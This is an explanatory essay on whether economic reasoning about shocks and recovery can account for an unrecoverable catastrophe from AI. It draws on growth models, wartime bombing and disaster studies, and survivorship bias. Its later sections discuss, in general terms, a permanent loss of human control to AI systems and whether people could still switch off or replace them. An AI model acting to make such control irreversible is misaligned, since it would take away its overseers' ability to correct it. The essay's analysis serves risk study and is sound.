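# Can economic reasoning about shocks and recovery account for unrecoverable catastrophe from AI?

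## What is the argument from recovery, and what is the objection to it?

In economics, a shock is an event, such as a recession, flood, war or pandemic, that pushes output, population or welfare off its previous path. Recovery usually follows, and economists use that word in two senses. The economy recovers fully if it returns to the path it would have followed without the shock, and partially if it starts growing again but along a lower path, so that some of the loss is permanent.

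An AI incident is a harmful event caused by an AI system's failure or misuse. It can be of any size, from a hospital losing its records to a blackout across several countries. Many people expect societies to handle such incidents as they handled boiler explosions and air crashes, by clearing up, compensating the victims, tightening the rules and carrying on. Critics reply that an unrecoverable catastrophe would leave nobody able to do this. Such a catastrophe means human extinction, or the permanent loss of either the capacity to rebuild civilisation or human control over its course.

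The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026) states the contrast clearly. It is the text of the Giblin Lecture that Andrew Leigh, an economist and government minister, gave at the University of Tasmania on 21 May. Leigh observed that economists are used to financial crises, fires and wars, and that recovery from these is possible, a feature so familiar that they rarely mention it. Extinction allows "no rebound, no catch-up growth, no later generation to repair the damage". Leigh puts any lesser catastrophe that permanently rules out recovery in the same class. These catastrophes therefore differ from other shocks in structure as well as size, and even an enormous war belongs with recessions because people rebuild afterwards.

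### A shock that fades and a risk that accumulates

Suppose a disaster cuts output to 20 per cent below its previous path, and a tenth of the remaining gap closes each year. After *t* years the gap is 20 × 0.9^*t* per cent. Half of the gap closes in under seven years. If the previous path was flat, the total output lost over all future years is very large but finite, equal to two years' normal production.

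Negative feedback, a response that works against the disturbance that caused it, closes the gap. After a flood, high prices draw in goods and builders, and after a crash, an inquiry leads to a stricter rule. Many writers use the term for the opposite, a spiral in which harm causes more harm. The research firm Citrini, for example, described a scenario in which AI disruption causes more disruption through a "negative feedback loop with no natural brake". In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, the economist Brian Albrecht objected that the brake exists and "it's called prices": when supply goes up, the price falls, and people buy more. Albrecht grants that panics and downward spirals happen, but he thinks dampening is the default and a forecaster needs a specific story for why it would fail.

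Modelling extinction requires two more concepts. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. An absorbing state is one that a model can enter but not leave. Leigh cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance (about 17 per cent) of an existential catastrophe over the coming century, with AI that does not share human aims accounting for about ten percentage points. Spread evenly over the hundred years, one in six is a hazard rate of a little under 0.2 per cent a year. Nobody can check Ord's estimate against a historical record, but it is adequate for illustrating the arithmetic.

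| Years from now | Output gap after a 20 per cent shock | Chance of having avoided the absorbing state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 11.8% | 99.1% |
| 10 | 7.0% | 98.2% |
| 20 | 2.4% | 96.4% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 91.3% |
| 100 | under 0.1% | 83.3% |

Both columns use the same kind of formula, a number below one multiplied by itself year after year. This shrinks the damage in the middle column and the chance of having survived in the right-hand column, and that chance never rises again.

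### The argument in four premises

The argument from recovery is the claim that a world with AI will continue to behave as described in the middle column. The version below is a reconstruction. Several economists hold parts of it, but it would be unfair to attribute the whole argument to any one of them.

1. Harm from AI arrives in graded sizes, with small incidents more common than large ones.
2. People survive each incident and repair the damage.
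3. They learn from the incident what went wrong.
4. They correct the technology, the rules or the incentives faster than the danger grows.

If all four hold, each incident leaves people better prepared for the next, and the one that would end everything never comes.

History gives some support to the idea that catastrophes come in graded sizes. In *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, a study of disasters since 1500, events that kill 1 per cent of the population occur about twice a century, and events that kill 10 per cent occur about once in five centuries. The larger events are ten times rarer but kill ten times as many people, so they account for as many expected deaths as the smaller ones. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, the economist Robin Hanson (2007) put even more weight on extreme events, arguing that most of the expected harm from wars and earthquakes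 lies in those that kill most people on Earth.

The pattern also cannot hold at every death rate. Extended to a death rate of 100 per cent, it implies one human extinction every 5,000 years, which is hard to reconcile with a species a few hundred thousand years old. The record includes only disasters that people survived, so it is weak evidence about disasters that nobody survives, and none of the disasters in it were caused by AI.

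Albrecht's claim that markets dampen shocks by default is the closest thing to a general mechanism for repair, but Albrecht was not writing about mass death. Hanson gives a reason to doubt that repair keeps pace with damage. Productive societies depend on many kinds of capital that people have carefully matched to one another. A large disruption can upset this matching and discourage cooperation, so that productivity falls by more than the direct damage would suggest.

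John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, defends relying on learning and correction. In July 2026, more than 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a short statement on AI called "We Must Act Now" (Fortune, 2026). Cochrane attacked it in a Cato Institute podcast. He said that early aeroplanes were dangerous too, and that no regulator told Orville Wright how to set the flaps. With airline safety, he said, "there are problems and you figure them out and you fix them". On jobs, he advised reacting in real time if trouble appears. He was more concerned about unknown dangers than lost jobs, and applied the aviation comparison to them as well. The conversation did not cover human extinction, so his remarks do not answer that concern.

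The economist Joshua Gans (2024) formally analyzed proposals to delay AI until people understand its harms, and concluded that the right pace depends on how regulators learn. If they learn from real-world use, faster adoption generally reveals the harms sooner, and regulators can react. The case for speed is even stronger when society can reverse the adoption. Much of the dispute over AI catastrophe is about whether society can reverse AI adoption.

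The pace at which the hazard changes also matters. If the hazard rate starts at 0.2 per cent a year and correction halves it every ten years, the chance that the catastrophe ever happens is about 3 per cent. If growing capability doubles it every ten years instead, the chance is nearly 60 per cent within fifty years. These rates of change are invented, but they show how much depends on the fourth premise. Both cases would involve accidents, inquiries and new rules, and for the first decade people could hardly tell which one they were in.

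Cochrane expects society to have time to adapt because productivity will rise slowly, but the dangers could arrive sooner than the gains. The growth economist Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Until AI automates the great majority of the weak links, the remaining human tasks hold back growth. The same structure may make the risks arrive sooner, because damage to a single link can do great harm. Jones's example is a bad actor who uses an AI with superhuman programming skill to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

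### The objection

Each of the four premises holds only while people can still act. A small incident is a warning only to people who are still around when a larger one happens. Repair requires survivors with tools, skills and some authority. Someone has to hold the inquiry, and someone has to be able to switch the system off or make its owner do so.

The aeroplane crashes Cochrane cites could make flying safer because each one killed people on board but left investigators, manufacturers, courts and the rest of the flying public alive to learn from it. An accident that killed everyone would leave nobody to learn from it.

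A January 2026 essay published by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) puts the point more bluntly: "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". Its author thinks AI could more likely than not lead to extinction, and wants an international ban on developing more powerful systems. The logical point does not depend on that estimate and would hold even if the chance were one in a thousand.

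Leigh draws a more modest conclusion from the same idea. When the worst outcome is terminal, we cannot learn from failure and try again, so uncertainty about the odds is a reason to put more weight on prevention. Leigh also distinguishes dangers by their speed. Late action can still make survival possible with many environmental harms and some pandemics, but it is much less likely to do so when events arrive abruptly or cascade faster than institutions can respond.

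The objection applies even if people survive. People who had permanently lost control over the course of civilisation might be numerous and well fed but still unable to correct anything. Whether that is a serious possibility depends on what one takes AI to be. The economist Jakub Growiec complains that colleagues typically think, "by an unspoken assumption", that AI will always be a normal technology, a tool in people's hands. If it does remain a tool, someone will always control it, and most of the objection fails except where that person does the damage. Growiec is reporting conversations, not a survey, but *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect support. It found that experts disagree about the economic effects mainly because they hold different beliefs about what highly capable systems would do to an economy, and less because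 they disagree about how fast AI will progress.

### What economists discussed as AI risk in 2026

Much of what economists called AI risk that year was recoverable. According to the July statement, AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and far faster, and economists and others must help build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer it (quoted in MIT Stone Center, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). The only risk the statement names is large-scale job displacement, which it gives as an example.

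*AI Risks* (2026), Duncan Weldon's 25 September column for the Clark Center, a forum known for its polls of economists, starts much closer to the subject. It opens with current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic, who had said publicly that they saw a real risk of AI wiping out the human race. Whether or not one takes that scenario seriously, Weldon writes, there are other AI risks that few can safely ignore, and the ones that worry markets are overvaluation, concentration and circular financing. The largest technology companies looked set to invest around $800 billion that year, and Goldman Sachs expected AI investment to rise from 1.8 per cent of American GDP in 2026 to 2.8 per cent in 2028. Weldon worries most about what a reversal would do to the wider economy. Such a crash would be a shock in the textbook sense. Weldon sets extinction aside without arguing that it is impossible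 or unimportant.

In the same month, Korinek, Jones and colleagues modelled the American economy to 2030 under modest, substantial and extreme change (*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, 2026). In their scenarios, AI takes over a growing share of cognitive work, productivity rises, and displaced workers must look for jobs in other occupations. By 2030 GDP is 1.6, 8.3 or 32 per cent higher than it would be without AI. In the extreme case growth reaches 15 per cent a year, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

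"Extreme" describes the amount of economic change in this model, and none of the three scenarios contains a catastrophe. Korinek and colleagues list catastrophic risks among the forces their framework omits, along with business cycles, politics and financial disruption, and they add that any of these could matter in any scenario. The public version of the model, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, carries a similar disclaimer. The omission does not mean that the economists involved think the risk is nil. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, an earlier paper, Jones (2023) weighed faster growth against the chance that AI ends in human extinction. The scenario paper addresses a different question, so its worst case is not the worst case for AI.

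### Representation and prevention

People in this debate often conflate two complaints about economics. One is that economic theory cannot represent an outcome without recovery. The other is that economists wrongly expect societies to correct course before such an outcome occurs.

The complaint that economic models cannot express an unrecoverable catastrophe fails if an economist can write that outcome down, and several have, at least on paper. Leigh, for example, multiplies welfare by a term that equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. Modellers choose whether to include such a term, and many common models omit it.

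The objection about correction is empirical, so no formula can settle it. A defender of the argument from recovery can concede that nobody would repair an extinction and still maintain that smaller incidents will prompt enough correction to prevent one. This gives up the premise about repair for the largest event and relies entirely on the other three premises. The position is coherent and could be true, but it needs evidence about how warnings, courts, insurers and prices work when danger is growing, which the history of rebuilding after floods and wars does not provide.

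A person can also accept one of the two complaints and reject the other. Leigh, for example, includes extinction in a standard welfare formula without difficulty, but expects markets and governments to spend too little on preventing it.

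## How fully have societies recovered from past disasters?

In *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), the philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill set out to explain why countries recover so quickly from earthquakes, floods and invasions. An enemy burns a country and carries off nearly everything movable, yet a few years later "everything is much as it was before". Mill found this unsurprising because people constantly use up their wealth and replace it. He estimated that people had made most of England's wealth within the previous twelve months. An invader therefore destroys mostly things that the inhabitants would soon have used up and had to make again. They suffer hardship without their usual stocks, but rebuild them by working as hard as they always do.

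Mill wrote that rapid repair "mainly depends on whether the country has been depopulated". Enough people must survive the attack and not starve afterwards, and they must keep their skill and knowledge. Mill also assumed that the land, its permanent improvements and most of the durable buildings would remain.

More than a century later, the economist Jack Hirshleifer looked for the same pattern in modern disasters. He wrote RAND's historical survey *Disaster and Recovery* (1963) for the US Air Force, which wanted to know what would follow a nuclear war. He judged that history did not support the popular picture of survivors sinking into savagery. Economies recovered quickly where property was fairly secure and governments did not impose general price controls. He added that nobody could prove that social breakdown would never happen, especially after "the unprecedented catastrophe of nuclear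 war". In *Economic Recovery* (1965), he concluded that a nuclear attack would bring a period of privation but that the historical record did not justify pessimism about ultimate recovery. The Fraser Institute's *Can Economies Recover Quickly from Disaster?* (2023) retells several cases from the 1963 survey.

### Why lost capital comes back

The growth model that Robert Solow published in 1956 turns Mill's idea into arithmetic. Output depends on capital (*K*), labour (*L*) and productivity (*A*), which covers technology and everything else that makes people and machines more useful. With a capital share of one third, the formula is

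*Y* = *A* × *K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3).

Suppose a war destroys half the capital and harms nobody. Output falls to 0.5^(1/3), or about 79 per cent, of its previous level. Each remaining machine now has twice as many workers, so its return rises by about 59 per cent.

Output rebounds because it fell by less than the capital stock did. Suppose that before the war people invested 100 a year, just enough to replace worn-out capital and equip a growing, more productive workforce. Afterwards they save the same share of a smaller income, so they invest 79. With half as much capital, they need only 50 for those purposes. The remaining 29 adds to the capital stock, and output climbs back towards its old path.

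Near that path, the gap closes each year by a fraction equal to labour's share multiplied by the sum of depreciation, population growth and technical progress. If these three add up to 8 per cent, the fraction is two thirds of 8 per cent, or 5.3 per cent, and half the gap closes in roughly 13 years. (That is the standard approximation. For a loss as large as this one, the exact answer is about 12.)

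The much faster recovery Mill described fits the same formula. He was thinking of food, stock and simple tools, which wear out quickly. If depreciation alone were 50 per cent a year, half the gap would close in about two years. A modern economy relies on long-lived factories and power stations, so it has to rebuild more that would not otherwise have needed replacing soon.

The example assumes that the disaster leaves people, skills and institutions intact, so labour and productivity stay on their old paths. The results change a great deal if the disaster also kills workers. In the table below, population resumes its old growth rate after the disaster but never makes up the loss.

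| What the disaster destroys | Output gap at once | After 13 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the capital | 21% | 10% | 1% |
| Half the workforce | 37% | 43% | 49% |
| Half of both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When half the workers die, output keeps falling relative to its old path because the survivors have more buildings and machines than they can maintain. When people and capital both halve, each survivor has as much capital as before, so output does not rebound. Output per person is normal, but total output is permanently half of what it would have been. A lasting fall in productivity, through lost knowledge or broken institutions, would also permanently lower output relative to its old path.

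The Black Death of 1348–1350 is the best-known case of a disaster that killed workers but left fields and buildings intact. *Disaster and Recovery* (Hirshleifer 1966) traces its economic and political effects through the first decade and into the following century. Judging such a disaster by the survivors' income can miss most of the damage.

### Evidence of strong recovery

The Allied bombing of Japan in the Second World War comes close to a natural test of how societies recover from the loss of physical capital. It hit 66 cities, killed about 300,000 people, and destroyed almost half of the cities' buildings and two thirds of their productive capacity. Davis and Weinstein asked in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002) whether the bombed cities returned to their earlier size relative to other Japanese cities or stayed permanently smaller.

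Davis and Weinstein compared the population growth of 303 Japanese cities between 1940 and 1947 with their growth from 1947 to 1960. To isolate the effect of the bombing, they used only the part of the wartime change that deaths and destroyed buildings could explain. An estimate of 0 would mean that cities regained none of the population they had lost relative to other cities, and −1 would mean that they regained all of it. The estimate was −1.05. After adjusting for differences in growth before the war, it was −0.76 by 1960 and −1.03 by 1965. The typical city therefore fully recovered its relative size within 15 to 20 years.

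Refugees going home could explain much of this recovery, since an average of only 1 per cent of residents died in the 144 cities with casualties. But returning refugees cannot explain the recovery of Hiroshima, where the atomic bomb immediately killed about 21 per cent of the population, or Nagasaki, where the bomb killed 8.5 per cent. Both cities still returned to their pre-war growth trends, Hiroshima a little later than most. Public spending does not explain the recovery either. The four most heavily damaged cities grew by between 55 and 96 per cent, and reconstruction spending accounted for less than one percentage point of that growth.

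The result concerns each city's share of Japan's population, which would not have changed if bombing had made every city equally poor. About 80 per cent of the cities in the sample, with 37 per cent of the urban population, were almost undamaged, and people, food and materials could move from them and from the countryside to the bombed cities.

Hamburg recovered even faster in some respects. In a later Econlib encyclopedia entry, Hirshleifer describes the fire-bombing of July and August 1943, which destroyed about half the city's buildings and killed 40,000 people, less than 3 per cent of those at risk. Electricity, gas and telegraph services were adequate within days of the last raid, and the central bank reopened on the seventh day. Within a few months the city was back to 80 per cent of its former productivity. The Solow model cannot produce recovery this fast because it has no idle capacity.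 In an emergency, people work longer hours, run surviving machines harder, live in tents and use lorries as buses.

Whole countries are a harder test because they have no untouched hinterland of their own. In *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues (2010) studied consumer spending per person in 24 countries, using data that mostly began before the First World War. Earlier models of rare disasters, following the economist Robert Barro, had treated the whole fall in output as immediate and permanent. Nakamura and colleagues instead estimated how long each disaster lasted and how much of the fall was temporary.

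They identified 53 disaster episodes, most of them connected with the two world wars and the Great Depression. On average, consumption fell to 29 per cent below its normal path at the worst point and ended up 14 per cent below it, so countries recovered about half of the loss. The losses varied widely. The Second World War permanently lowered French consumption by only about 7 per cent, whereas South Korea's long disaster from 1940 to 1960 lowered its consumption by 48 per cent.

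### Evidence of lasting loss

The Solow example also implies that growth after a disaster should run faster than normal until output has caught up. In *Growth Dynamics: The Myth of Economic Recovery*, Cerra and Saxena (2008) looked for this catch-up in 190 countries between 1960 and 2001. They estimated how growth normally evolves and then traced output in the years after each financial crisis, civil war or political upheaval. They found a partial rebound after civil wars and no significant one after financial crises.

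*The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (Cerra and Saxena, 2018) reviews those results and puts the lasting loss of output at about 5 per cent after a balance-of-payments crisis and 10 per cent after a banking crisis. The IMF's Chinese edition of the article also gives about 15 per cent for the two together. Growth typically returns to its usual rate, but without the period of faster growth needed to bring output back to its old path.

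The original *Growth Dynamics* paper underestimated the damage from civil wars. Mueller (2012), in a comment with the same title, showed that the paper had miscoded when wars started and ended. With correct coding, the average civil war reduced output by 18 per cent, more than any other type of crisis in the original paper.

Cerra and Saxena argue that an unsustainable boom before the crisis does not usually exaggerate the measured loss, because countries do not usually grow unusually fast before crises and recessions. In *Booms, Crises, and Recoveries* (2017), they widened the search to recessions of all types and again found permanent losses on average. Hakamada, Lama and Medina (2025) describe the same pattern since the 2008 global financial crisis. Output in advanced and emerging economies never returned to its earlier trend, contrary to what textbook models and official forecasters expected,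 which they call one of the most puzzling facts about the crisis.

Banking crises don't destroy physical capital, so the Solow mechanism may not apply to them. Tropical cyclones are a fairer test because they mainly destroy buildings, crops and equipment. In *The Causal Effect of Environmental Catastrophe on Long-Run Economic Growth*, Solomon Hsiang and Amir Jina (2014) reconstructed every country's exposure to about 6,700 cyclones between 1950 and 2008. Whether a country has a bad storm year is largely a matter of chance, so they compared each country's growth across years of greater and lesser exposure.

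After cyclones, incomes fell relative to their earlier trend and had not recovered twenty years later. A cyclone year at the 90th percentile of severity left income per person 7.4 per cent lower after two decades, equal to losing 3.7 years of normal development. The effect appeared in both rich and poor countries. The loss built up through slightly slower growth over about fifteen years, so people living through it would hardly have noticed. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the Solow example, in which the damage is greatest on the first day and growth is faster than normal afterwards.

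*Recovery from economic disasters* (Ćorić and Škrabić Perić, 2024) covers 180 disasters in 38 countries over two centuries, and 204 disasters in 182 countries since the Second World War. It defines a disaster as a cumulative fall in output of at least 10 per cent. On average, the loss rises above 26 per cent within a few years and is still above 20 per cent twenty years after the start. Full recovery takes more than fifty years. In the Solow example, the gap shrinks from 21 per cent to under 7 per cent in twenty years, so the typical disaster must damage more than the capital stock, or prevent people from rebuilding it.

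It is hard to tell whether the losses are permanent or just very slow to disappear. Ćorić and Škrabić Perić note that the usual statistical tests are poor at distinguishing the two, and much of the research on financial crises uses post-war data that cover too short a period to show a recovery that takes half a century. The evidence against quick and full recovery is still strong, and economists produced most of it, so it is unfair to accuse the whole profession of assuming that economies always recover.

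None of this is evidence of collapse, however. A country growing at 2 per cent a year that permanently loses 20 per cent of its output is about eleven years behind where it would have been, but its people still work and invest. Economic scars are examples of partial recovery, which differs from the unrecoverable catastrophe that critics cite them to warn about.

### What the recoveries had in common

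In nearly every successful recovery, most of the people had survived the disaster. About 1 per cent of people died in the average bombed Japanese city, and fewer than 3 per cent in Hamburg. Hirshleifer wrote that "people proved tougher than structures". The survivors also kept their knowledge, so a German engineer whose factory burned down in 1943 still knew how to run one in 1948.

Help from undamaged places was just as common. Hirshleifer separates community-wide disasters, such as a flood or an air raid, from society-wide ones, such as total defeat, revolution or widespread famine. After a community-wide disaster, supplies, money and volunteers almost always arrive from outside. A society-wide disaster threatens the network of trade and law that this help depends on. In the past, the most vulnerable link was the exchange of food for manufactured goods between countryside and city. When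 money loses its value or governments cap food prices, farmers stop delivering food. City people then leave to find something to eat, and industry shrinks, which gives farmers even less reason to sell. Moscow and Petrograd lost more than half their inhabitants between 1917 and 1920.

Recovery also requires the destruction to stop. Davis and Weinstein chose to study the bombing of Japan partly because it was clearly temporary, with the heaviest attacks falling in the last five months of the war. South Korea's far larger permanent loss covers a world war and then a second war on its own soil. This is a single case, and poverty and partition may explain part of the loss, but we would expect such a result if repeated destruction undoes repairs.

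Russian industrial output in 1920 was about 20 per cent of its 1913 level, and the Bolsheviks continued to damage the economy after winning the civil war by requisitioning crops and suppressing trade. In March 1921 they replaced requisitions with a tax and legalised private exchange, and by 1923 industrial output was 75 per cent above its 1920 level. The Fraser Institute calls this a boom, but by the same figures, output in 1923 was still only about 36 per cent of its pre-war level, so an economy can grow rapidly and still be far from recovered.

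West Germany's turnaround was just as sudden and went much further. Official rations had at times been barely 1,000 calories a day, so hungry townspeople travelled to barter with farmers. In June 1948 the American authorities cut the money supply by 93 per cent, and the economist Ludwig Erhard began to abolish price controls. Goods reappeared in the shops the next day. Short-haul rail traffic dropped to less than 40 per cent of its earlier volume, because people no longer had to travel for food. Hirshleifer concluded that recovery from a society-wide disaster depends on a government able to restore property rights and markets. But the reforms cannot fully explain Germany's recovery, because it also had intact neighbours and an occupying power rich enough to feed it.

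These conditions help explain why some societies did not recover. Hirshleifer mentions ancient Crete and the Maya, whose civilisations never came back, and the centuries after the fall of Rome. In each case, people elsewhere survived and eventually settled the area, traded with those who remained or learned from what was left.

*The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, considered a large Soviet nuclear attack on American military and economic targets. It judged that even a few million survivors could sustain a reasonably modern economy if circumstances were favourable. It found it harder to judge whether they could organise themselves, because they would come disproportionately from rural areas and lack some key industrial and technical skills. Hirshleifer's optimism about ultimate recovery was based on cases in which outsiders could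 help. An AI catastrophe could also differ from these cases in other ways, especially if the cause of the damage were still active afterwards.

### Disasters that nobody could have recorded

Every disaster in these studies left survivors who could record it. A milder form of this selection affects economic statistics. Nakamura and colleagues could use only countries with uninterrupted annual data from before the First World War, which excluded Russia and China. Countries where war or revolution interrupted the statistics are likely to be among the worst hit. Ćorić and Škrabić Perić could include Russia and China because they measured output, which has records for more countries and longer periods than consumption does.

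The extreme case is a disaster that kills everyone. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2010) named the resulting bias in *Anthropic Shadow*. The paper covers asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and similar natural hazards, whose frequency scientists estimate by counting past events. People can only do this counting on a planet where no such event has prevented them from existing, so the record on any inhabited planet will make these disasters look less likely than they really were.

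In their simplest example, a catastrophe has a 50 per cent chance of happening, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Of a hundred planets in this position, fifty would avoid the catastrophe and five would survive it. Observers would then exist on 55 planets, and only five of those, or 9 per cent, would have a catastrophe in their past. Observers who took 9 per cent for the true chance would underestimate it more than fivefold. If the catastrophe were always fatal, no observer would find one in their planet's past, however likely it had been.

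Critics reply that survival is evidence. Imagine many worlds, half of which face a 50 per cent chance of extinction each century and half a 1 per cent chance. After ten centuries, about one in a thousand of the dangerous worlds still has inhabitants, compared with nine in ten of the safer ones, so about 99.9 per cent of inhabited worlds are safer ones. A person who learned nothing from having survived, on the grounds that nobody could have observed anything else, would still put the chance of living in a safer world at 50 per cent, which is far too low. Defenders of the shadow answer that we have one history rather than a collection of worlds, and that we should take our own existence as given before weighing other evidence. Philosophers disagree about which treatment is right.

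The critics seem to me to have the stronger argument about the numerical example. The shadow also has a practical limit, because scientists can often study a hazard through evidence that does not depend on human survival. Craters on the Moon, for instance, help them estimate how often large objects strike in our part of the solar system.

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used how long humans have survived to put an upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from natural hazards. Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk had been one in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would have been less than one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. They thought it was probably below one in 87,000, and that survivorship bias was unlikely to change these bounds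 much. Their reasoning counts against using the anthropic shadow to argue that nature is far more dangerous than it looks.

Humanity's survival over 200,000 years does not offer the same reassurance about AI as it does about natural hazards, because our ancestors were never exposed to AI. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues expressed the same reservation about nuclear and biological war.

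## What would make damage from AI unrecoverable?

Unless a disaster kills everyone, we can't tell from the death toll alone whether people will recover. Hiroshima recovered from enormous destruction. But people could hand control of armies, courts and power grids to AI systems and never be able to take it back, even if nobody died.

### Three permanent endpoints

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three permanent outcomes that public debate often lumps together. One is extinction, meaning that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A catastrophe that killed billions would not count as extinction if anyone survived. Even if the survivors could no longer have children, humanity would not be extinct while they lived, though it soon would be unless they found a technical remedy.

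Damage would also be unrecoverable if humanity permanently lost the capacity to rebuild civilisation. People would survive, but they could never again organise, produce and invent enough to give humanity a viable future. Recovery in this sense requires less than what economists call full recovery, because survivors need not recreate today's institutions or return to the old path of output. Sienicki and Sienicki give no numerical threshold, so anyone applying the definition has to specify which abilities matter and how much of each is enough.

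The remaining endpoint is the permanent loss of human control, in which people lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and every realistic means of regaining it. They may still be healthy and rich. People can let machines make decisions without losing control, as long as they can change a system's goals, challenge its decisions and replace it. People could lose control gradually, without any disaster.

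The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say in *AI Survival Stories* that humanity fails to survive if it goes extinct, if its numbers stay drastically reduced for thousands of years, or if people can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives. They don't count political rule by AI systems if it leaves people a good deal of personal freedom. Sienicki and Sienicki would count such rule if it were permanent and drastically limited humanity's future.

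This disagreement is partly moral, because it depends on how much self-government is worth to people who are otherwise content. The broader definition seems more useful to me for thinking about recovery, because people under a kind ruler they could never remove would have no remedy if the ruler later became harmful.

### Why long damage need not be permanent

The longer a collapsed society goes without starting to recover, the stronger the evidence that it cannot, though that evidence never becomes conclusive. Suppose that a society able to recover has a 1 per cent chance of starting to do so each year. After a century, 37 per cent of such societies would still not have started. An observer who began with even odds that recovery was impossible, and saw none in that century, would then put the chance at 73 per cent. After three centuries without recovery, the figure would be 95 per cent.

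Sienicki and Sienicki therefore hold that neither a failure to recover by some date nor a low estimated chance of recovery proves that a loss is permanent. Anyone who calls a loss permanent has to explain why every realistic route to repair will stay closed. Someone with a good explanation could call a loss permanent on the day it happened.

A long collapse is more dangerous than a short one, because another disaster may strike before people have recovered. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, call this a capability risk. A society loses an ability it needs for long-term survival, and a threat it could once have handled eventually destroys it. They consider how likely civilisation is to never recover from a collapse an important open question.

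If the yearly chances of recovery and extinction stay constant, the probability that recovery comes first is roughly the chance of recovery divided by the sum of the two chances. With a 1 per cent chance of recovery and a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction, people recover first about 91 per cent of the time. If the chance of recovery is also 0.1 per cent, they recover first about half the time.

Natural hazards alone are probably much less dangerous than that. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used humanity's long survival to derive an upper limit of one in 14,000 on the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes. Even at that limit, the slow society would recover before going extinct about 93 per cent of the time. A small and weakened population might face worse odds, especially if the AI systems or weapons that caused the collapse were still around.

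### Adding up the risk

Sienicki and Sienicki use a short formula to separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that it proves permanent. Let *P* be the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI over some period, and let *Q* be the chance of avoiding all three endpoints if that catastrophe happens. Then

total risk = *P* × (1 − *Q*) + the risk of reaching an endpoint without such a catastrophe.

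If, for illustration, *P* is 10 per cent and *Q* is 0.95, the catastrophe contributes 10 per cent × 0.05, or 0.5 per cent. If there is also a 1 per cent chance of reaching an endpoint without a catastrophe, for example by gradually losing control, the total is 1.5 per cent.

In this example, two thirds of the risk comes from paths that don't involve a disaster. Even if perfect preparation for recovery raised *Q* to 1, a risk of 1 per cent would remain. Economists who study only shocks and rebuilding would miss this remaining risk, however good their model of rebuilding.

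*Q* is the chance of avoiding all three endpoints, so it depends on how likely they are to occur together. Suppose that after a catastrophe each endpoint has a 2 per cent chance of happening. *Q* is 0.94 if they never occur together and 0.98 if they always do. Multiplying the three separate chances of escape gives 0.941, but that is correct only if the endpoints are independent. They probably are not, because the same damage could lead to more than one of them.

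*Q* can also fall when safety improves. Suppose the 10 per cent chance of catastrophe consists of an 8 per cent chance of a milder one and a 2 per cent chance of a more severe one. People avoid every endpoint after 99 per cent of the milder catastrophes and 79 per cent of the severe ones. A new safeguard then prevents three quarters of the milder catastrophes and none of the severe ones.

| | Before the safeguard | After the safeguard |
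|---|---|---|
| Chance of a milder catastrophe | 8% | 2% |
| Chance of a severe catastrophe | 2% | 2% |
| *Q* | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Risk through a catastrophe | 0.50% | 0.44% |
| Total risk | 1.50% | 1.44% |

The safeguard makes the world slightly safer, but *Q* falls because a larger share of the remaining catastrophes are severe. Someone who judged the safeguard by *Q* alone would wrongly reject it.

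The example assumes that preventing milder catastrophes does not change the chance of a severe one. If people learn from the milder ones, preventing them could make a severe one more likely. If that chance rose from 2 to 2.3 per cent, the increase would cancel the whole benefit.

The formula is true by definition, so it cannot show that the numbers put into it are realistic. Estimating *Q* requires looking at what people would have left after a catastrophe.

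### A test for recoverability

The past recoveries depended on surviving people, their skills, outside help and an end to the destruction. Recovery from an AI catastrophe would also depend on whether people could still stop or replace the systems involved. These factors suggest six conditions that an investigator could check after a catastrophe or estimate beforehand.

| Condition | What to check |
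|---|---|
| A viable population | Whether enough people of childbearing age survive, and whether they can reach one another |
| Retained knowledge | Whether survivors or usable records can teach farming, medicine, engineering and repair |
| Energy and food | Whether supplies can continue without fuel, parts or software that no longer arrive |
| Ability to coordinate | Whether people can communicate, trust what they hear and agree on who directs repairs |
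| An end to the harm | Whether the cause has stopped, or will stop without human action |
| Power to switch off or replace AI systems | Whether people can do so in practice, and keep essential services running meanwhile |

Losing a condition for recovery does not make the damage permanent if people can use the others to restore it. Engineers who can work together can rebuild a power station. A few thousand people can have millions of descendants. Lost knowledge is harder to replace, but people discovered it once and would have ruins, tools and perhaps books to help them.

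Two failures have no such remedy. If everyone is dead, nobody can restore anything. And if the cause of the harm is still active and people cannot stop it, it can undo whatever they repair. The last two conditions in the table are therefore especially important for AI.

The middle conditions can still fail together and keep one another from recovering. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a society may keep its equipment and experts but lose the ability to bring them together where they are needed. Failed communications delay repairs, and the delay keeps communications down. The Russian cities that emptied after 1917 were in a similar trap until a change of policy freed them. A trap is permanent only if something prevents every such change, including changes made by people elsewhere.

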